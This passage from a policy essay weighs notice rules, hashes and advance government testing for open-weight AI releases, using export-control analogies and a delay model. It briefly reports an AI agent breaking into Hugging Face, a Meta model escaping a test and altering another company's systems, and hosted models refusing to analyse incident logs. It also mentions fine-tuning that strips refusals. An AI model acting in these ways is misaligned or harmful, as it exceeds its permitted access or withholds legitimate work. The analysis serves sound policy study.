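The encryption emails went to BIS and the NSA. The NSA is a sensible choice to assess a model's hacking abilities, which it already measures under Executive Order 14409, but biological risks need different specialists. BIS could receive every email at one address and forward it to the right laboratory. Emails about software flaws could also go to Gold Eagle, which Commey describes as a public-private clearinghouse that checks vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to those who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, but the announcement included no figures on how many flaws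 anyone had fixed as a result.

A notice rule for open weights could easily copy the encryption rule's deadline, which is the moment of upload. For a famous developer, however, officials would learn little from the email that they could not read in the news. Commey compares the dates of five open-weight releases. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing the largest version of GPT-2 to publish it, and Moonshot waited eleven days to publish Kimi K3's weights. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the day their developers announced them. An email at upload would not have arrived before the announcement in any of these cases. The email would be more useful for a capable model from a company that reporters don't follow.

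The notices could also create a record of when models were released. Commey argues that judging whether holding a model back helped requires knowing when its developer announced it, offered it as a hosted service and published the weights, and when particular groups could actually use it. Notices could supply the first three dates for American models.

### Updates, modified copies and mirrors

Under the encryption rule, publishers who send a web address do not have to send another notice when the code there changes. If the same rule covered weights, a developer could replace the file at a reported address with a much more capable model without notifying anyone. The duty would work better if it applied to the file rather than the address. A developer would then send a new hash after any further training that used at least a tenth as many operations as the original training, but not after correcting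 the manual.

BIS could then drop the duty to report a change of web address, because a hash identifies the same weights wherever they are hosted. As under the encryption rule, a university that copied the file onto its own server would not have to notify BIS.

People also compress models to fit on smaller computers, often by storing each weight with fewer digits. A weight of 0.7134 might become 0.71. The compressed file has a new hash but nearly the same abilities. It resembles a compiled version of source code. Under the encryption rule, the email about the source code also covers the compiled version, and BIS could likewise let the notice about the original model cover compressed versions.

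Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples, is harder to handle. A hospital might fine-tune a model to teach it the hospital's abbreviations, and someone else might do it so that the model stops refusing to help with cyberattacks. Both can take very little compute. Neither copy would need an email if BIS counted only the compute used for fine-tuning, but both would if it also counted the original training.

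Thinking Machines' tests suggest a way around this. The company assumed that someone would strip out the refusals, so it measured what its models could do without them. If the original developer reports such results, officials will know roughly what stripped copies can do before anyone makes them. Only versions trained much further would then need their own notices.

### The cost of not notifying

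Under the encryption rule, posting code without a required email can be an unlicensed export. Treating open weights the same way would penalize people who weren't responsible for sending the email. If a company in Texas forgot to send it, a student in Ohio who fine-tuned the model and a hospital in Norway that installed it would be handling controlled technology without knowing it.

BIS could avoid this by returning to the structure it used for source code before 2016. The weights would stay subject to the EAR, but a license exception would let anyone publish and share them, whether or not the developer had sent the email. A developer who didn't send it would owe only a modest fine, which would also make the rule easier to defend under the First Amendment.

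As long as published weights stay subject to the EAR, BIS could use is-informed letters to restrict transfers of a model that anyone can already download. Open-weight developers might dislike this, and BIS would need to give up that power in the rule if it wanted them to trust the arrangement.

### One release and 200 modified versions

Suppose that on June 20 an American company posts a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and by July 20 other people have posted 200 modified versions. Of these, 120 are compressed copies, 70 are fine-tuned for ordinary tasks, 8 are fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, and 2 were trained further with at least a tenth of the original compute. The number of filings would depend strongly on which of these versions the rule counts as new models.

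| Versions that need a filing | Filings | Total time writing emails, at five minutes each | Total testing time, if each gets 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original only | 1 | 5 minutes | 21 days |
| The original and the 2 with substantial further training | 3 | 15 minutes | 63 days |
| The same, plus all 78 fine-tuned versions | 81 | 6 hours 45 minutes | 1,701 days |
| Every version | 201 | 16 hours 45 minutes | 4,221 days |

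BIS estimated that an encryption notice would take five minutes. The counts assume that every author is in the United States. If half of them lived abroad and did not file, officials would hear about fewer versions, but people could download just as many.

Sending emails would take little effort even under the widest definition, although 120 of them would report copies with no new abilities. Advance access would take far more, because the NSA would have 201 models to test, most of them nearly identical. The modified versions also could not appear on the schedule above, since someone who downloaded the original on June 20 and changed it the same day could not post the result until July 11. Only the definitions that produce one or three filings are practical for advance access.

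Now suppose the original model can find a serious flaw in a common office router, that officials need a week to discover this, and that the manufacturer needs another week to write a fix.

| Date | Email at release | 21 days' advance access |
|---|---|---|
| May 30 | Officials have nothing to test | The NSA receives the weights and starts testing |
| June 6 | Officials have nothing to test | The NSA finds the flaw and tells the manufacturer |
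| June 13 | Officials have nothing to test | The manufacturer issues a fix |
| June 20 | The email arrives as the public starts downloading | The public starts downloading |
| June 27 | Officials find the flaw and tell the manufacturer | Router owners have had the fix for two weeks |
| July 4 | The manufacturer issues a fix | Router owners have had the fix for three weeks |
| July 20 | 200 modified versions are online | 200 modified versions are online |

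The fix comes out a week before the model with advance access but two weeks after it with an email, and by then attackers may have found the flaw too. Officials who learn of the flaw on June 27 can still warn network operators and ask hosting sites to take the model down, but they cannot recover copies that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, makes the same point about all open-weight models, and American technology companies conceded in their July 2026 letter defending open weights that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

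### What a head start can achieve

The router example is optimistic, because a fix protects only the people who install it. Federal agencies had three weeks by default to patch flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, reported in May that the US cybersecurity agency CISA was considering cutting that deadline to as little as three days. Under the three-week deadline, an agency that received a fix on June 13 could leave its routers exposed until July 4.

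Some defenders move faster. Before any wider release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Uren notes that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities after getting access. A few weeks' notice can be enough for a browser maker to protect its users, because it can send them updates directly, but it often isn't enough for a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment.

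Uren doubts that holding models back achieves much overall. The engineer Niels Provos used older commercial and open-weight models, with software to coordinate them, to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. An expert attacker could do the same during the head start. This weakens the case for delay as a defense against skilled attackers more than against novices who need the newest model to do the work for them.

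Biological risks are different because 21 days would not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a July 2026 post that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defense takes years even in the best case. If tests found on June 6 that a model could do this, the finding would reduce the risk only if someone then changed the model or kept it private.

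The purposes of the two notices differ most on timing. The government learned from an encryption notice which code existed, and a codebreaking agency could use that information for as long as people used the code. A notice about weights is most useful before publication, when an official can still warn a manufacturer or persuade a developer to wait. A notice sent on the day of release would help investigators and researchers afterward but do little to prevent the first attacks.

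### A model of who gains from delay

Commey's paper expresses the argument about delay mathematically. In it, a laboratory has built a model that could help both attackers and defenders. The laboratory can keep the model on controlled servers, give selected defenders early access and publish later, publish the weights with default safeguards, or publish them with hardly any.

Withholding the model does not stop everyone from getting something as good. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, distill the hosted model or wait for a rival's release, and defenders have some of the same options. Commey assumes that each group's chance of succeeding stays constant over time, so a rate of λ a year gives an average wait of 1/λ years. His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

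Under these assumptions, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). This is also the share of the model's usefulness that immediate release adds for that group. After one year, it is about 39 percent for sophisticated adversaries and 50 percent for defenders, so restriction holds back defenders more than these adversaries. Restriction works best against opportunistic attackers, the least capable group, for whom the share is close to 100 percent because they have almost no other way to get such a model.

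To rank a policy r, Commey adds up its benefits and harms over time:

W(r) = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits, H is the flow of harm, and ρ discounts later years. I is a one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. Harm grows faster than the gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities, so one large gap does more harm than two gaps half its size.

With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.07. Publishing with safeguards scores −1.11, controlled access −1.46, and publishing with few safeguards −1.96. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards came first in 43.6 percent of them, a defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8 percent.

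Commey chose the inputs behind these percentages to illustrate the argument, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. No one has measured the most important inputs, such as how long defenders take to turn access into protection. When he widened the input ranges, controlled access came first in 32.3 percent of cases, and when he narrowed them it fell to 7.7 percent. BIS can't rely on the paper to choose a policy, but could use it to work out which facts would change the choice.

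One of its formulas bears directly on a 21-day rule. It gives the probability that a typical defender puts protection in place before a sophisticated adversary gets a substitute and before the weights become public:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The adversary's rate is λ, defenders deploy protection at rate μ, and the window lasts τ years. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 per year, which means deployment takes nearly five months on average. The probability is about 13 percent for a 21-day window (τ = 21/365) and 18 percent for a 30-day window.

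The adversary's speed hardly matters over so short a period, since tripling λ lowers the probability only from 13 percent to 12. The defenders' speed matters much more. If they needed two weeks on average rather than five months, the probability would be about 76 percent. To get more from a short window, a government would do better to help defenders patch quickly than to add a few days.

Even 13 percent may be too high for the Secure AI Act, because the formula assumes that defenders have the model on the first day. Under the bill, the model would go to the NSA, which would first have to find the flaws and then report them to defenders.

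### When a waiting period becomes a license

Suppose the NSA's tests show on June 15 that the company's model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Under the Secure AI Act, the company could still publish on June 20. Many companies would hold back after such a warning, if only to avoid blame, but protection would depend on their choosing to do so. If officials could make the company wait until they were satisfied, the review would become a license.

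MacCarthy (2026), a Georgetown technology policy scholar, accepts this consequence in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, arguing that mandatory reviews would be ineffective unless the government also banned models that failed them. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release, but his post doesn't specify what should happen to a model that does badly. His critics have taken him to want a licensing system. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses.

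The June 2026 letter to Anthropic shows the risk of such powers. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the letter, which took two hosted models offline for 18 days, helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight alternatives and showed customers that Washington had a kill switch for American AI. A statutory review would be more predictable than a sudden letter, but developers would still have to plan for a possible refusal.

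Staged release could provide some of the same time with less compulsion. Thinking Machines proposes that a developer first offer a model to a limited group on its own servers, then to the public with monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Until the weights are published, the developer can cut off anyone who misuses the model, and can let customers fine-tune it without giving them the weights. An essay on Just Security similarly recommends basing the form of release on each model's risks instead of trying to keep public information from particular countries.

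A notice rule could reward this approach. If a company had already offered its model as a hosted service for 21 days and let officials use and fine-tune it, BIS could count those days toward any waiting period. Officials would get time to test the model without delaying the company. They would learn less than from the weights themselves, but hosted fine-tuning would let them check what happens when someone removes the model's refusals.

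For the virus case, Congress could let the government ask a court for more time when tests reveal a danger on a short published list. This power would not affect ordinary releases. In the rare cases where the government used it, it would amount to licensing and would need the First Amendment protections that Vagle recommends for any licensing of weights. A rule that required only an email would avoid the constitutional problem but would provide no remedy when tests reveal a danger.

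### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 brought these design questions into public debate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distilling American models. On July 24, more than 200 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government not to prohibit open weights and to avoid "premature restrictions".

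Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter and wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Amodei also opposed a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

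The main disagreement is over who benefits from open weights. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets many teams find and fix flaws. An incident that same month supports their case. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. When the company's staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial hosted models, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on their own machines.

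As Commey points out, this was one incident with no controlled comparison, and companies could also solve the problem by giving verified responders hosted models with fewer restrictions. In response to the general claim, Amodei says the opposite seems at least as likely, relying mainly on biology. Both sides may be right about their own examples. A software maker can fix a flaw in days, but nobody can patch the human immune system that fast, so we can't infer much about defense against biological viruses from evidence that open models help cyber defenders.

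MacCarthy thinks the government can review open models without banning them. He uses Meta to show why review should not depend on how a model is released. In a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks the successor's wider availability is no reason to exempt it from testing.

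Opponents say that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its guardrails, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can remove them from closed models too, but this is a weak reply because a company that runs its own model can watch for this and cut off the user. A better reply is that developers can test the model with its guardrails removed, as Thinking Machines did. Commey adds that guardrails can be worth having even if experts can strip them, because they may deter casual misuse. Whether they are worth having depends on how much misuse they prevent and how much they interfere with legitimate work.

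MacCarthy also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The figure of minutes is an estimate, but the basic point is hard to dispute. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all these companies. He compares the result to gun control, which reduces harm without disarming every criminal.

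Other writers have also looked beyond the developer. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) is more hostile to export controls and calls on the government to abandon those that fail, but it also points to the firms that provide access to models. Another essay on Just Security questions whether controls can do more than buy time when developers on every continent share and adapt open weights.

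Chokepoints are more likely to stop a careless novice than a foreign intelligence service, which can keep a copy on its own computers. They would also give notices a practical use, because a hosting company could automatically compare uploads with a list of reported hashes and find exact copies of a dangerous model. This would miss the 120 compressed copies in the example, because each would have a different hash.

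### Foreign models

A notice duty on American publishers would not apply to many of the strongest open-weight models. Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures placed Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025.

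Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. Officials therefore did not need an emailed notice to find the model, and anyone could begin testing it eleven days before the weights were released. For prominent foreign models, the government needs skilled testers and enough chips more than it needs notices.

Foreign releases also reduce what the government gains by delaying an American one. Commey argues that if a state already has an equally good model, restricting a release leaves that state's abilities unchanged and deprives defenders of a tool. Restriction is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough casual misuse and irreversible harm to make up for that loss. Buyers can also switch quickly to foreign models. According to a Lawfare essay, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's June letter to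 Anthropic and advertised that any company could run it on its own hardware.

The United States could use access to its market to regulate foreign models. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, favors the same mandatory safety tests for Chinese models as for all others. In a later article, he proposes requiring compliance for access to American customers, which he thinks would give Washington leverage in safety talks with Beijing. But if Moonshot refused the tests, American businesses would in effect be banned from using its models, while attackers abroad could still download the weights. Amodei made that objection to banning Chinese models, and he accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it is also at risk from them.

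Officials would learn much more from American notices if China restricted exports of its open weights, because American releases would then more often be the most capable open models in the world. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open weights. The Sinica Podcast discussed a *Financial Times* report that China's commerce ministry was leading talks with large technology companies about transfers of model weights abroad.

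### Small developers

A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt almost every small developer that trains a model from scratch. The burden would fall on people who modify large models, and many of them might overlook the requirement, as small publishers did with the encryption email. A hosting site could solve most of this problem by adding a box to its upload form, calculating the hash and sending the email itself.

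Advance access would be much harder on small developers. A large company can plan a release around a 21-day wait, but a university group that improves a model every week would always have a public version three weeks behind its latest work. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a law firm that examined Anthropic's proposals, warns that restrictions may favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Commey explains that a company selling hosted access has an incentive to support restrictions because it earns more when others cannot publish, whether or not the public is safer. He adds that a company can also publish too freely, because other people bear the harm from misuse.

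Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. That would work for most small developers, but not for the eight people in the example who removed the refusals from a very capable model. BIS would not learn about the copies that worry it most if it exempted these eight for being small, but they would have the least reason to comply if it included them. Requiring the original developer to test a version without refusals would give officials most of the same information before any of the eight started work.
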